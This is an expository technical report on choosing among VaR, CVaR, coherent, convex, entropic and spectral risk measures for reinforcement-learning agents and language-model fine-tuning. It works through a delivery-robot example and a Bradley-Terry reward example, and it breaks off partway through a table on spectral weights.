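# Choosing among coherent, spectral and distortion risk measures for agent objectives

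## What a risk measure does in an agent's objective

A risk measure turns the probability distribution of an uncertain result into a single number. Banks and insurers use risk measures to decide how much capital to hold against losses. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent's objective is normally an average, which a designer can replace with a risk measure so that rare bad outcomes count for more than they would in the average.

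In the standard set-up, an agent acts in an environment step by step and receives a numerical reward at each step. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The return, Z, is the total reward over one episode, which is one run from start to finish. Because the environment involves chance, the same policy can produce different returns in different episodes. The return distribution gives the probability of each possible return. The goal of ordinary training is to find the policy with the highest mean return.

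An agent that maximises the mean outcome ignores how widely outcomes vary. It is indifferent between a certain 100 and a coin flip for 0 or 200, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that her self-driving car does not crash on average. Judging a policy only by its worst possible outcome is no better, since a car whose only goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. Most of the measures a designer would want lie between the mean and the worst case.

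### Quantiles, VaR and CVaR

The running example uses two invented policies for a delivery robot. Policy A takes the short route and returns 100 with probability 0.90, 40 with probability 0.09 (a delay) and -1000 with probability 0.01 (a crash). Policy B takes the slow route and returns 80 every time. The mean of A is 90 + 3.6 - 10 = 83.6, so an agent that maximises the mean takes the short route.

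Value at risk (VaR) at level alpha is the alpha-quantile of the return, which is the smallest return z for which the probability of getting z or less is at least alpha. For policy A, VaR at alpha = 0.05 is 40, because the crash accounts for only 1% of episodes and the next-worst return, 40, makes up the rest of the worst 5%.

VaR marks where the bad tail begins and does not depend on how far down the tail goes. If the -1000 were minus a million, VaR at 0.05 would still be 40. Majumdar and Pavone give a starker example, restated here in terms of returns. One controller yields -1, -2 or -3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and another yields -1, -1.99 or minus ten billion with the same probabilities. VaR at 0.3 is -2 for the first and -1.99 for the second, so an agent that maximises VaR picks the controller that risks a catastrophic loss.

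Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction alpha of outcomes. At alpha = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as alpha shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst case. For policy A at alpha = 0.5, the worst half contains the return of -1000 (probability 0.01), the return of 40 (0.09) and enough of the return of 100 to fill the remaining 0.40. The average is (-10 + 3.6 + 40) / 0.5 = 67.2. At alpha = 0.1, only the two lowest returns are left, and the average is (-10 + 3.6) / 0.1 = -64.

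Splitting the lump of probability at 100 matters. A common shortcut defines CVaR as the average of all returns at or below VaR. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give that version, and it works for continuous distributions. For policy A at 0.5 it fails: VaR is 100, every outcome is at or below 100, and the shortcut just returns the mean, 83.6. The same paper also has a formula that handles both cases, and so does *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026):

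CVaR_alpha(Z) = max over η of { η - (1/alpha) · E[(η - Z)⁺] }

Here η is a threshold, and (x)⁺ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. For policy A with η = 100, the average shortfall below 100 is 0.09 × 60 + 0.01 × 1100 = 16.4, so CVaR is 100 - 16.4/alpha at every level alpha from 0.1 upwards.

### A decision that turns on the level

Policy B's outcome never varies, so its CVaR is 80 at every level. Policy A's CVaR, 100 - 16.4/alpha, equals 80 when alpha = 0.82, so the two policies tie at that level. A higher alpha favors A, and a lower one favors B.

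| Risk level alpha | VaR of A | CVaR of A | Choice under CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 100 | 83.6 | A |
| 0.9 | 100 | 81.8 | A |
| 0.82 | 100 | 80 | either |
| 0.5 | 100 | 67.2 | B |
| 0.1 | 40 | -64 | B |
| 0.05 | 40 | -168 | B |
| 0.025 | 40 | -376 | B |
| 0.01 | -1000 | -1000 | B |

Lowering alpha from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the value of A by less than 15 points but changes the decision, while lowering it further to 0.01 reduces the value by more than a thousand points without changing the decision again. The alpha at which the agent is indifferent also depends on the alternative. It would be 0.41 if the slow route paid 60 instead of 80, and about 0.16 if it paid nothing. So an alpha of 0.5 has no fixed behavioural meaning, and a designer who picks it because it sounds moderate has not yet settled how the agent should treat the risk of a crash.

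### What changes in training

Ordinary training maximises the mean of Z over policies, whereas risk-sensitive training maximises ρ(Z), where ρ is the chosen risk measure. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) states the problem in this general form. The reward function and the environment stay the same, but the risk measure changes which episodes most influence learning.

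Liu and colleagues show the mechanism in language model fine-tuning. A reward model trained on human preferences scores each response, and the usual objective is the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Very safe answers can offset harmful ones in that average. Their method samples several responses to a prompt, and a second network predicts the threshold η for that prompt and alpha. Each response with score G then counts as η - (1/alpha)(η - G)⁺. Every response above the threshold gets the same credit, η, while each point below the threshold subtracts 1/alpha points from that credit, or 20 points when alpha = 0.05.

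Because of the flat part, raising policy A's best outcome from 100 to 500 does not change its CVaR at 0.1, which remains -64. An agent trained on that objective gains nothing from making good episodes better. This may be acceptable for medical advice, but Liu and colleagues warn that too much caution can reduce helpfulness and diversity in casual conversation or creative writing.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* writes CVaR in an equivalent form, as the lowest mean that an adversary could produce by reweighting the outcomes without multiplying any outcome's probability by more than 1/alpha. At alpha = 0.5, the adversary can at most double a probability. Doubling the crash to 0.02 and the delay to 0.18 leaves 0.80 for the good outcome, and the mean is again 67.2. An agent that maximises CVaR at 0.5 therefore values policy A as if the crash and the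 delay were each twice as likely.

None of this guarantees a better tail in practice. Rawat trained a network on a ten-period stock-ordering problem with occasional spikes in demand. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced this type of network, which learns the quantiles of the return and not only the mean. When the agent chose its orders by averaging all quantiles, its mean return over the worst 5% of episodes was -57.5. Averaging only the lowest 5% of quantiles raised this to -55.3. Exact dynamic programming gave a benchmark of -51.5, so in this experiment the error from imperfect learning was larger than the effect of switching to the cautious objective.

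### Where the measures came from, and why papers disagree on names

Finance and insurance developed most of these tools first. In *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, Wang and Chapman (2021) trace the modern axiomatic theory to operations research and financial engineering. They describe Harry Markowitz's work on portfolio variance in the 1950s as a forerunner and say CVaR reached its modern form in the early 2000s. Control theory had its own line of work. In 1972 Howard and Matheson replaced the mean with an exponential criterion that, for mild risk aversion, roughly subtracts a multiple of the variance. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, regard that paper as the first in the field. Heger introduced several risk measures to machine learning in 1994. Majumdar and Pavone later argued that robotics should adopt the axioms of finance, which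 they noted had already influenced bank regulation. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, changed its guidelines to replace VaR with CVaR.

That history explains a nuisance. Finance counts losses, where a high number is bad, and so do many robotics papers, which call them costs. Finance also tends to name a level by the part of the distribution outside the tail. The market-risk rules published by BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, require banks to compute expected shortfall (another name for CVaR) at a "97.5th percentile, one-tailed confidence level". In terms of returns, with alpha as the worst fraction, that is alpha = 0.025. Here is how several sources would write the average over the worst 5% of outcomes, with the value each would report for policy A:

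| Source | Random quantity | Name of the level | Value for policy A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | return | alpha = 0.05 | -168 |
| Rawat | return | CVaR95 | -168 |
| Wang and Chapman | cost | alpha = 0.05 | 168 |
| Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz | payoff, with the sign flipped | alpha = 0.05 | 168 |
| BIS | loss | 95% confidence level | 168 |

From here on, this report uses the convention in the first row, where Z is a return, higher is better, and alpha is the worst fraction. Someone who reads "CVaR95" as alpha = 0.95 and enters it into code that expects the worst fraction gets 82.7 for policy A instead of the intended -168, and so sends the robot down the short route. Even careful papers can confuse a reader. The formula in Majumdar and Pavone averages over the worst fraction alpha of costs, but the sentence beside it has the phrase "upper (1-α)-tail".

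### Family, level and span

A designer who replaces the mean with a risk measure chooses the measure's family and its level separately. The family could be VaR, CVaR, or one of the many measures that spread their weight more gradually over the distribution, such as the Wang transform from insurance. Axioms, which are conditions that any sensible measure should meet, help narrow the choice of family. The level, which is alpha for CVaR, sets how cautious the measure is within its family.

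The designer also chooses the span of time over which to measure risk, and it is easy to make this choice by accident. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) distinguishes static risk, which the designer measures once on the total return, from dynamic (or nested) risk, which builds up recursively along the trajectory. CVaR at the same alpha can produce different behaviour under the two. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that a popular family of algorithms built on learned return distributions, including quantile networks, arrives at policies that are optimal for neither the static nor the dynamic objective.

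For language models, the designer must also choose which set of outcomes the worst fraction is taken from. Liu and colleagues take CVaR over the possible responses to each prompt, then take an ordinary average over prompts. A prompt to which nearly every answer is bad therefore gets no extra weight.

### Randomness in outcomes and ignorance about the model

The discussion so far has treated policy A's probabilities as known. In practice, the 0.01 is an estimate from a simulator or a log of past trips, and it may be wrong. Dabney and colleagues distinguish intrinsic uncertainty, the randomness that the return distribution describes, from parametric uncertainty about the estimates themselves. They note that classic approaches to risk build on intrinsic uncertainty. Other papers call the two aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

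Suppose the designer has two candidate models of the short route and considers them equally likely. In one, the crash never happens, and A returns 100 with probability 0.91 and 40 with probability 0.09, for a mean of 94.6. In the other, the crash has probability 0.02 and the mean is 72.6. Averaging the two models gives the original policy A, with its 1% crash probability and mean of 83.6. For a single trip, this uncertainty between models is the same gamble as a known 1% crash probability. Over a thousand trips, though, the known 1% means about ten crashes, whereas the two models mean either none or about twenty. If the second model is true, the slow route is better even by the plain mean.

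CVaR on the return distribution of one fixed simulator accounts for randomness within the simulator, but only partly for errors in the simulator itself. Because CVaR reweights outcomes, an agent with alpha = 0.5 already allows for a crash twice as likely as in the simulator. But reweighting only multiplies probabilities, so an outcome with zero probability in the simulator still has zero probability afterward. If the agent trains in the model without crashes, the CVaR of A never falls below 40, however small alpha is.

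A risk measure accounts for uncertainty about the model only if the designer sets it up to do so. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies CVaR to beliefs about the model by taking the policy's expected return under each candidate model, then averaging over the worst fraction of models. For policy A this gives 72.6 at both alpha = 0.5 and alpha = 0.1, because the expectation within each model has already averaged out the crash. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead takes CVaR of the total return, which combines uncertainty about the model with randomness in outcomes, and gives 67.2 and -64 at the same two levels. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stacks two risk measures, one for outcomes and one for uncertainty about the model. Rawat describes a robust alternative for cases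 where nobody can assign probabilities to the models. The designer specifies a set of possible transition laws, and the agent plans against the worst of them.

*RACER* (2024), a paper on a robot that learns to drive fast, argues that caution about missing data is especially important during training and exploration, when the model has not yet converged and a crash can damage the robot and set back learning.

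## Deciding which axioms the objective should satisfy

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four axioms for measuring the risk of financial positions and called any measure that satisfies all four coherent. They checked existing rules against the axioms, including those of US securities regulators. For robotics, Majumdar and Pavone add two more axioms, comonotone additivity and law invariance, which finance researchers had already studied.

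### The six axioms

Let Z and Z' be two returns that depend on the same uncertain outcome ω, such as the weather and traffic on a given day. The agent maximises the risk-adjusted value ρ(Z).

Monotonicity says that a policy which does at least as well in every outcome cannot have a lower value:

if Z(ω) ≤ Z'(ω) for every ω, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z')

If a better battery means the delivery robot earns at least as much as before on every trip, the value of its policy must not fall.

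Translation invariance concerns guaranteed amounts, written as a constant c:

ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c

A guaranteed bonus of 5 raises the value of every policy by 5, so it changes no decision. Hamel (2015) calls this property cash-additivity in *Monetary Measures of Risk* and explains that adding a deposit of s units of cash to a position lowers its risk by s. In the running example, policy A (the short route) has a CVaR of -64 at alpha = 0.1, so a guaranteed payment of 64 would bring its value to 0.

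Positive homogeneity concerns scale. For any β ≥ 0,

ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z)

Policy A's CVaR at 0.5 is 67.2. If the designer switches from dollars to cents, this value becomes 6,720 and policy B's goes from 80 to 8,000, so the agent still takes the slow route.

Subadditivity gets its name from finance, where ρ is a risk and lower is better: the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks. For values, where higher is better, the inequality turns round:

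ρ(Z + Z') ≥ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z')

Suppose two robots follow policy A and their crashes are independent. CVaR at 0.1 is -64 for each robot, and these two values sum to -128. The CVaR of their combined return is -74, because the robots rarely crash in the same episode.

Comonotone additivity covers the case where pooling does not help. Two returns are comonotone if they rise and fall together, so that (Z(ω) - Z(ω'))(Z'(ω) - Z'(ω')) ≥ 0 for every pair of outcomes. In that case,

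ρ(Z + Z') = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z')

If the two robots share a software fault and always crash together, the pair is worth exactly -128.

Law invariance says that only the distribution matters:

if Z and Z' have the same distribution, then ρ(Z) = ρ(Z')

A law-invariant objective gives an agent the same score whether its crashes happen on wet days or dry days, as long as their probability and returns are the same. This is convenient in training, because an algorithm that has learned the return distribution can compute ρ from that alone.

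The table below follows Majumdar and Pavone's table of which popular measures satisfy which axioms, except in one cell. It includes two measures not yet introduced. Standard semi-deviation is the mean minus a multiple of the typical deviation on the bad side only. The entropic measure is an exponential average, and its formula appears later.

| Measure | Monotone | Translation invariant | Positively homogeneous | Subadditive | Comonotone additive | Law invariant |
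|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Standard semi-deviation | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Entropic | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Mean-variance | no | yes (their table: no) | no | no | no | yes |

Mean-variance is translation invariant, because adding a constant to the return raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged. Hamel's statement that variance is neither monotone nor cash-additive is about variance without the mean.

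### What goes wrong without them

The mean-variance objective is the mean minus β times the variance. Majumdar and Pavone test it on two controllers that face four equally likely disturbances. In terms of returns:

| | Disturbance 1 | Disturbance 2 | Disturbance 3 | Disturbance 4 | Mean | Variance | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | -1 | -2 | -3 | -4 | -2.5 | 1.25 | -3.75 |
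| Controller 2 | -2 | -2 | -3 | -4 | -2.75 | 0.6875 | -3.4375 |

Controller 2 never does better than controller 1 and does worse under disturbance 1, yet with β = 1 the agent prefers it. In the paper's cost terms, where lower is better, controller 2 scores 3.4375 and controller 1 scores 3.75. Controller 1's good result under disturbance 1 widens the spread of its returns, and variance penalises spread above the mean as heavily as spread below it. An agent trained on this objective can therefore improve its score by discarding reward when its returns are high. In this example the agent prefers controller 2 whenever β exceeds about 0.44. Choosing a smaller β does not solve the problem, because variance grows with the square of the returns and the same failure occurs when returns are larger.

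VaR fails differently. Given the previous section's two controllers, an agent that maximises VaR at 0.3 accepts a 20% chance of losing ten billion for a gain of 0.01. VaR at 0.3 is the return at the 30% point, so a catastrophe confined to the lowest 20% of outcomes doesn't affect it. CVaR at 0.3 is about -2.67 for the safe controller and about -6.7 billion for the other.

According to the table, the only axiom VaR breaks is subadditivity. This axiom matters even though the example involves no sums. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) shows that every law-invariant measure that does not penalise diversification is built from CVaRs. CVaR at any alpha counts the lowest returns, so no measure built from CVaRs can ignore the bottom 20%. The paper also shows that CVaR is the least conservative of these measures that never gives a lower risk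 than VaR at the same level. This is a good reason for a designer used to VaR to regard CVaR as the natural replacement.

Adding the returns of two robots shows that VaR violates subadditivity. At alpha = 0.015, VaR values one robot on the short route at 40, because its 1% chance of a crash is below the threshold. Two independent robots on that route have a 1.99% chance of at least one crash, which is above the threshold, so VaR values the pair at -900 instead of 80, the sum of their separate values.

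VaR is still useful for expressing a chance constraint. Requiring VaR at alpha to be at least zero caps the probability of a bad event at alpha. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as hitting an obstacle. Chance constraints are a poor fit when some bad events are much worse than others.

### Coherent measures as worst-case expectations

The four axioms of Artzner and colleagues have an equivalent description, known as a representation theorem. For a finite set of outcomes, a measure is coherent exactly when

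ρ(Z) = min over p in M of E_p[Z]

where M is a closed, convex set of probability models and E_p[Z] is the mean return under model p. The agent evaluates each policy with whichever model in M is worst for that policy.

A measure that takes the lowest mean return over a set of models satisfies the axioms. If a return improves in every outcome, its mean improves under every model, so the lowest mean cannot fall. Adding a constant to the return adds that constant to every mean, and multiplying the return by a positive factor multiplies every mean by that factor, so the lowest mean changes in the same way. The value of a sum of two returns is at least the sum of their values, because the sum is evaluated under a single model, whereas two returns evaluated separately can each have a different worst model. Proving the converse, that every coherent measure has such a set, requires a theorem from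 convex analysis.

Different measures correspond to different sets. M contains only the designer's own model for the ordinary mean, every possible model for the worst case, and every model that multiplies no probability by more than 1/alpha for CVaR. A designer can also specify a set directly. In the previous section, policy A's mean return was 94.6 under one candidate model of the short route and 72.6 under the other. If M consists of these two models and their mixtures, policy A is worth 72.6 and the robot takes the slow route. Artzner and colleagues showed for finance that methods based on lists of scenarios can produce any coherent measure.

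The theorem links risk aversion to robustness because the same objective can be interpreted in two ways. It can describe an agent that treats its probabilities as correct and is averse to risk, or one that considers only the mean but allows for errors in its probabilities. If the set M is the same, the two agents make identical choices, which is why CVaR partially protects against a faulty simulator.

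But law invariance may put the protection in the wrong place. Suppose the 1% crash probability on one route comes from a hundred thousand logged trips, while on another route it is an engineer's guess. If the returns also match, a law-invariant measure must value the two routes equally. A designer who wants more caution on the second route must either add more pessimistic models of that route to M, which gives up law invariance, or raise the guess by hand. Majumdar and Pavone think law invariance should apply in any robotics application. Föllmer and Weber are less committed to it. They cite the Turner Review, a British report on the 2008 banking crisis, which criticised excessive reliance on a single model estimated from past data, and they stress that the general theory does not need a single agreed model. Their view seems better for agents that act where they have little data, although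 most training algorithms assume law invariance.

Measures that satisfy all six axioms form a narrower family, the weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. The next section covers how to choose the weights.

### Whether caution should depend on the stakes

Positive homogeneity is the axiom on which the sources disagree most. Majumdar and Pavone defend it on the grounds that a decision should not depend on the currency or unit used to measure costs. Multiplying every cost by 100, for example, may only mean counting in cents. The argument is stronger in reinforcement learning, where engineers often rescale rewards to keep training stable and do not want the rescaling to make the agent more risk-averse.

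Föllmer and Weber question the same formula because, under a coherent measure, an acceptable position stays acceptable however large the factor it is multiplied by. Policy A at alpha = 0.5 is an example. Its value is 67.2, so the agent prefers the short route to staying in the depot, which has a return of 0. If every return is multiplied by a million, so that a crash has a return of minus a billion, the value becomes 67.2 million and the agent still takes the short route.

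Convex risk measures drop positive homogeneity. They keep monotonicity and translation invariance and replace subadditivity with a condition on mixtures. For any λ between 0 and 1,

ρ(λZ + (1 - λ)Z') ≥ λρ(Z) + (1 - λ)ρ(Z')

Splitting a position between two alternatives is then at least as good as the weighted average of the two. Föllmer and Weber note that for measures with the first two axioms, any two of convexity, positive homogeneity and subadditivity imply the third. So a convex measure that is not homogeneous cannot be subadditive either. The representation changes as well:

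ρ(Z) = min over p of { E_p[Z] + penalty(p) }

A coherent risk measure either includes a model without penalty or excludes it, while a convex risk measure can include every model and assign larger penalties to the implausible ones.

The best-known example is the entropic measure, a form of Howard and Matheson's exponential criterion:

ρ(Z) = -(1/γ) log E[exp(-γZ)]

The penalty here is 1/γ times the relative entropy between p and the designer's own model. Relative entropy is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The value approaches the mean as γ approaches 0 and the worst case as γ grows. The entropic measures, including the mean as a limit, are the only ones that satisfy the first two axioms and also amount to maximising an expected utility, a result that Föllmer and Weber trace to Bruno de Finetti in 1931.

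The next table applies γ = 0.001 to the delivery robot with every return multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. The "implied crash probability" is the crash probability in the model that attains the minimum.

| Stakes | Entropic value of A | Value of B | Implied crash probability | Choice under entropic | Choice under CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 0.1 | 8.3 | 8 | 1.1% | A | B |
| × 1 | 74.7 | 80 | 2.9% | B | B |
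| × 10 | -5,397 | 800 | 99.8% | B | B |

The penalty explains the pattern. When little is at stake, a pessimistic model lowers the mean return by less than its penalty adds, so the minimizing model's crash probability stays close to the designer's 1%. At ten times the original stakes, the possible loss is much larger than the penalty, and the agent behaves as if a crash were almost certain. CVaR at 0.5 implies a crash probability of 2% in every row.

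An entropic agent with γ = 0.001 would thus risk a cheap robot on the short route but keep an expensive one off it, as most owners would want. However, γ is measured in inverse units of return, so if someone changes the rewards from dollars to cents without dividing γ by 100, the agent becomes a hundred times more risk-averse. As the last row shows, a value of γ that seems sensible for ordinary trips can also make the agent excessively cautious on trips worth ten times as much.

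The disagreement over positive homogeneity is about what a factor of ten in the rewards represents. If the factor is an engineering artefact, the axiom prevents it from changing the agent's choices, but if it means ten times the damage, the axiom makes the agent ignore a relevant difference. Both cases look the same in the formula, so the designer has to know which one applies. The clearest case for dropping the axiom, or at least for not using the same alpha throughout, is an agent that handles both $20 refunds and $2 million transfers.

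### Risks that the agent cannot diversify

Majumdar and Pavone argue for subadditivity because one robot, or one subtask, can hedge against another. But they also raise a doubt, using the example of a humanoid robot whose cost adds a term for leaning its torso away from the vertical to a term for letting its gaze drift from a target. The robot cannot take on one of these terms without the other, so it is unclear what the sum of their separate risks refers to. Majumdar and Pavone leave open whether low-level control should drop both subadditivity and comonotone additivity.

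This doubt weakens the argument for subadditivity but doesn't show that the axiom does harm. Under CVaR, the inequality still holds for the torso and gaze terms, though it has no use there. A controller whose risk measure isn't subadditive may, like one using VaR, ignore how large the losses are beyond a quantile, which matters as much for a falling humanoid as for a bank. If the only worry is that hedging has no meaning for the task, a designer can keep subadditivity to help guard against severe tail losses.

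A more damaging objection comes from finance. *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive? (2008)* shows that when two firms merge and a subadditive rule lowers their required capital, the risk of a shortfall can go up, because there is less of a buffer if both halves have large losses at once. A fleet of robots that share a repair budget has the same problem. The fleet's CVaR is lower than the sum of the robots' individual CVaRs because crashes are usually spread out. An operator who cuts the budget by the full difference will run short in a week when the crashes coincide.

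How much this matters depends on whether the robots fail together. Under CVaR, a fleet whose robots always fail together is worth the sum of their individual values, and any independence between them raises its value. The entropic measure is additive over independent returns, so the fleet is worth that sum when the robots fail independently, and less when their failures coincide. With γ = 0.001, two independent robots on the short route are worth 149.4, exactly twice the value of one. If they always crash together, the pair is worth only 112.2. Copies of one trained policy tend to share their mistakes, and an operator who fears this may prefer the entropic measure even though it fails the subadditivity axiom.

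*Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning* (Di Castro, Oren and Mannor, 2019) argues that useful risk measures need not be coherent. Its example is a gambler who wins or loses one dollar per round with equal probability and has to stop when the money runs out. The risk is bankruptcy within k rounds. The variance of the winnings is highest for a gambler with more than k dollars, who cannot go bankrupt in that time, and low for a gambler close to ruin, whose game may soon end. The paper concludes that limiting variance, or optimising VaR or CVaR, is arguably the wrong approach, and proposes fitting a risk function to simulated data instead.

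A small example suggests a narrower conclusion. With k = 2, a gambler who starts with one dollar goes bankrupt half the time, and one who starts with three dollars never does. CVaR at 0.25 of the winnings is -1 for the poorer gambler and -2 for the richer one, which wrongly ranks the richer gambler as riskier. If the return is instead the money each gambler holds at the end, translation invariance adds the starting sums, and the values become 0 and 1, which ranks them correctly. The wrong ranking comes from measuring winnings when the designer cares about wealth, and has little to do with coherence. Their argument does hold for a designer who cares only about the probability of ruin. Adding c to the return does not add c to that probability, so the monetary axioms do not describe it, and a chance constraint is the more natural tool.

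### Rewards that are not money

All of these arguments assume that costs are in money, as Majumdar and Pavone state before their first axiom. They interpret ρ as the deposit that an imagined certification agency would demand before allowing a robot to operate. They contrast monetary costs with more abstract ones, such as the squared deviations that control engineers commonly minimise. A guaranteed amount of money means the same thing everywhere, and a doubled loss is twice as bad, but many agents have rewards with neither property.

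The scores that steer the fine-tuning of language models are the most important case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) writes as

P(response y beats y' on prompt q) = σ(r(q, y) - r(q, y'))

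Here r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the same account for models that generate images, again with candidates for a single prompt.

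Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts. Adding 3 to every score on prompt 1 and nothing to the scores on prompt 2 would not change how well the reward model fits the human data. The network ends up with some offset for each prompt as a by-product of its architecture and training, but the comparisons contain no information about that offset.

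An agent that maximises the mean score is immune to this. Every policy faces the same prompts with the same frequencies, so the offsets add the same amount to every policy's mean. CVaR over a pool of prompts is not immune, because the offsets help decide which responses count as the worst. Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and policies P and Q each give one fixed response to each prompt:

| | Score on prompt 1 | Score on prompt 2 | Mean | CVaR at 0.5 |
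|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| P, with 3 added on prompt 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Q, with 3 added on prompt 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.5 |

The mean favours P by 0.25 both before and after the change. CVaR at 0.5 favours Q before the change and P after it, although no human preference has changed. Translation invariance does not prevent this reversal, because the added amount is constant within each prompt but differs between prompts.

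Whether a method has this problem depends on whether it takes the worst fraction across prompts or within each prompt. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies CVaR to returns from an existing reward model, and Liu and colleagues describe its objective as the average over the worst alpha-fraction of responses. If those responses span several prompts and the reward model learned from pairwise comparisons, the offsets matter. They would not matter with a toxicity classifier, for example, because its zero means the same thing on every prompt. Liu and colleagues take CVaR within each prompt, so an offset of 3 on one prompt raises that prompt's CVaR by 3 for every policy and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

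Computing CVaR within each prompt does not solve a separate problem with the size of the gaps between scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap measures how reliably people prefer one response to another. A gap of 4.6 corresponds to a 99% preference for the better response, and the worse one can be merely clumsy or can be lethal medical advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that the training signal for a pair fades as the model becomes confident about the order. Once people reliably reject both a bad response and a disastrous one, training therefore puts little pressure on the model to score the disastrous one much lower. CVaR is supposed to reflect how bad the tail is, but these scores may barely capture that.

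One possible remedy is to have people compare responses across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends this because two responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than two responses to the same prompt, which in theory makes the annotations more accurate. Such comparisons would also tie the offsets together, since the data would then include rankings of responses to prompt 1 against responses to prompt 2. However, people may not be able to make these judgements consistently when one prompt asks for a poem and the other for a drug dosage.

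Another option is to subtract the original model's average score on each prompt. This cancels the offsets, but the objective then measures how a response compares with the original model's average response. If the original model is already harmful on a prompt, an equally harmful answer scores zero. A designer who needs the tail to represent actual harm has to collect severity ratings on a scale that is the same for every prompt, such as estimated cost, and apply the risk measure to those.

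## Choosing how much weight each part of the return distribution gets

A designer who accepts all six of Majumdar and Pavone's axioms can still choose from a large family of risk measures. Each is a weighted average of the quantiles of the return, so choosing a measure means choosing the weights. CVaR at 0.1 spreads all its weight evenly over the worst tenth of outcomes. The axioms don't require such a sharp cutoff, and other measures in the family shift weight towards bad outcomes more gradually.

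### Three descriptions of the same weights

The literature describes these weights in three ways, and a designer will meet all of them in papers and code.

A risk spectrum φ(u) gives the weight of each quantile u, with u = 0 at the worst outcome and u = 1 at the best. If q(u) is the u-quantile of the return, the spectral risk measure with spectrum φ is

ρ(Z) = ∫₀¹ q(u) φ(u) du

Acerbi defined these measures in a 2001 preprint, *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, whose journal version appeared in 2002. A spectrum is admissible if it is never negative, never increases from the worst outcomes to the best, and has a total area of 1. Acerbi proved that the formula above gives a coherent measure exactly when the spectrum is admissible, and summarized the result as a rule that a coherent measure "assigns bigger weights to worse cases".

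A distortion function g(p) gives the total weight of the worst fraction p of outcomes. It rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. When outcomes are sorted from worst to best, an outcome that takes the cumulative probability from 0.01 to 0.10 gets the weight g(0.10) - g(0.01) instead of its probability, 0.09.

The third description is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels, such as half the mean (CVaR at level 1) plus half the CVaR at level 0.1.

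To get from a mixture to a spectrum, start with a single CVaR at level a. It averages the quantiles below a, so it gives each of them the weight 1/a and gives the others nothing. If the mixture puts a share m_i on the CVaR at level a_i, then quantile u collects m_i/a_i from every CVaR that reaches it:

φ(u) = sum of m_i/a_i over all levels a_i ≥ u

As u moves up the ranking, fewer CVaRs reach it, so the spectrum never rises. Each CVaR adds an area of m_i under the spectrum, and the m_i sum to 1, so the total area is 1. For a continuous range of levels, an integral replaces the sum.

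The reverse step starts from a non-increasing spectrum and cuts the area under it into horizontal strips. Because the spectrum never rises, every strip starts at 0. A strip from 0 to a with height h is CVaR at level a with weight a·h, so the strips together form a mixture of CVaRs.

To get from a spectrum to a distortion function, add up the weights from the worst outcome upwards:

g(p) = ∫₀ᵖ φ(u) du

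The slope of g at p is then φ(p), so g is concave exactly when the spectrum φ never increases.

The equal mix of the mean and CVaR at 0.1 makes a convenient check. Quantiles below 0.1 get 0.5 × 1 from the mean and 0.5 × 10 from the CVaR, which makes 5.5. Quantiles above 0.1 get only the 0.5 from the mean. For policy A, the delivery robot's short route:

| Return | Probability | Spectrum φ | Weight (difference of g) | Contribution |
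|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1000 | 0.01 | 5.5 | 0.055 | -55 |
| 40 | 0.09 | 5.5 | 0.495 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 45 |

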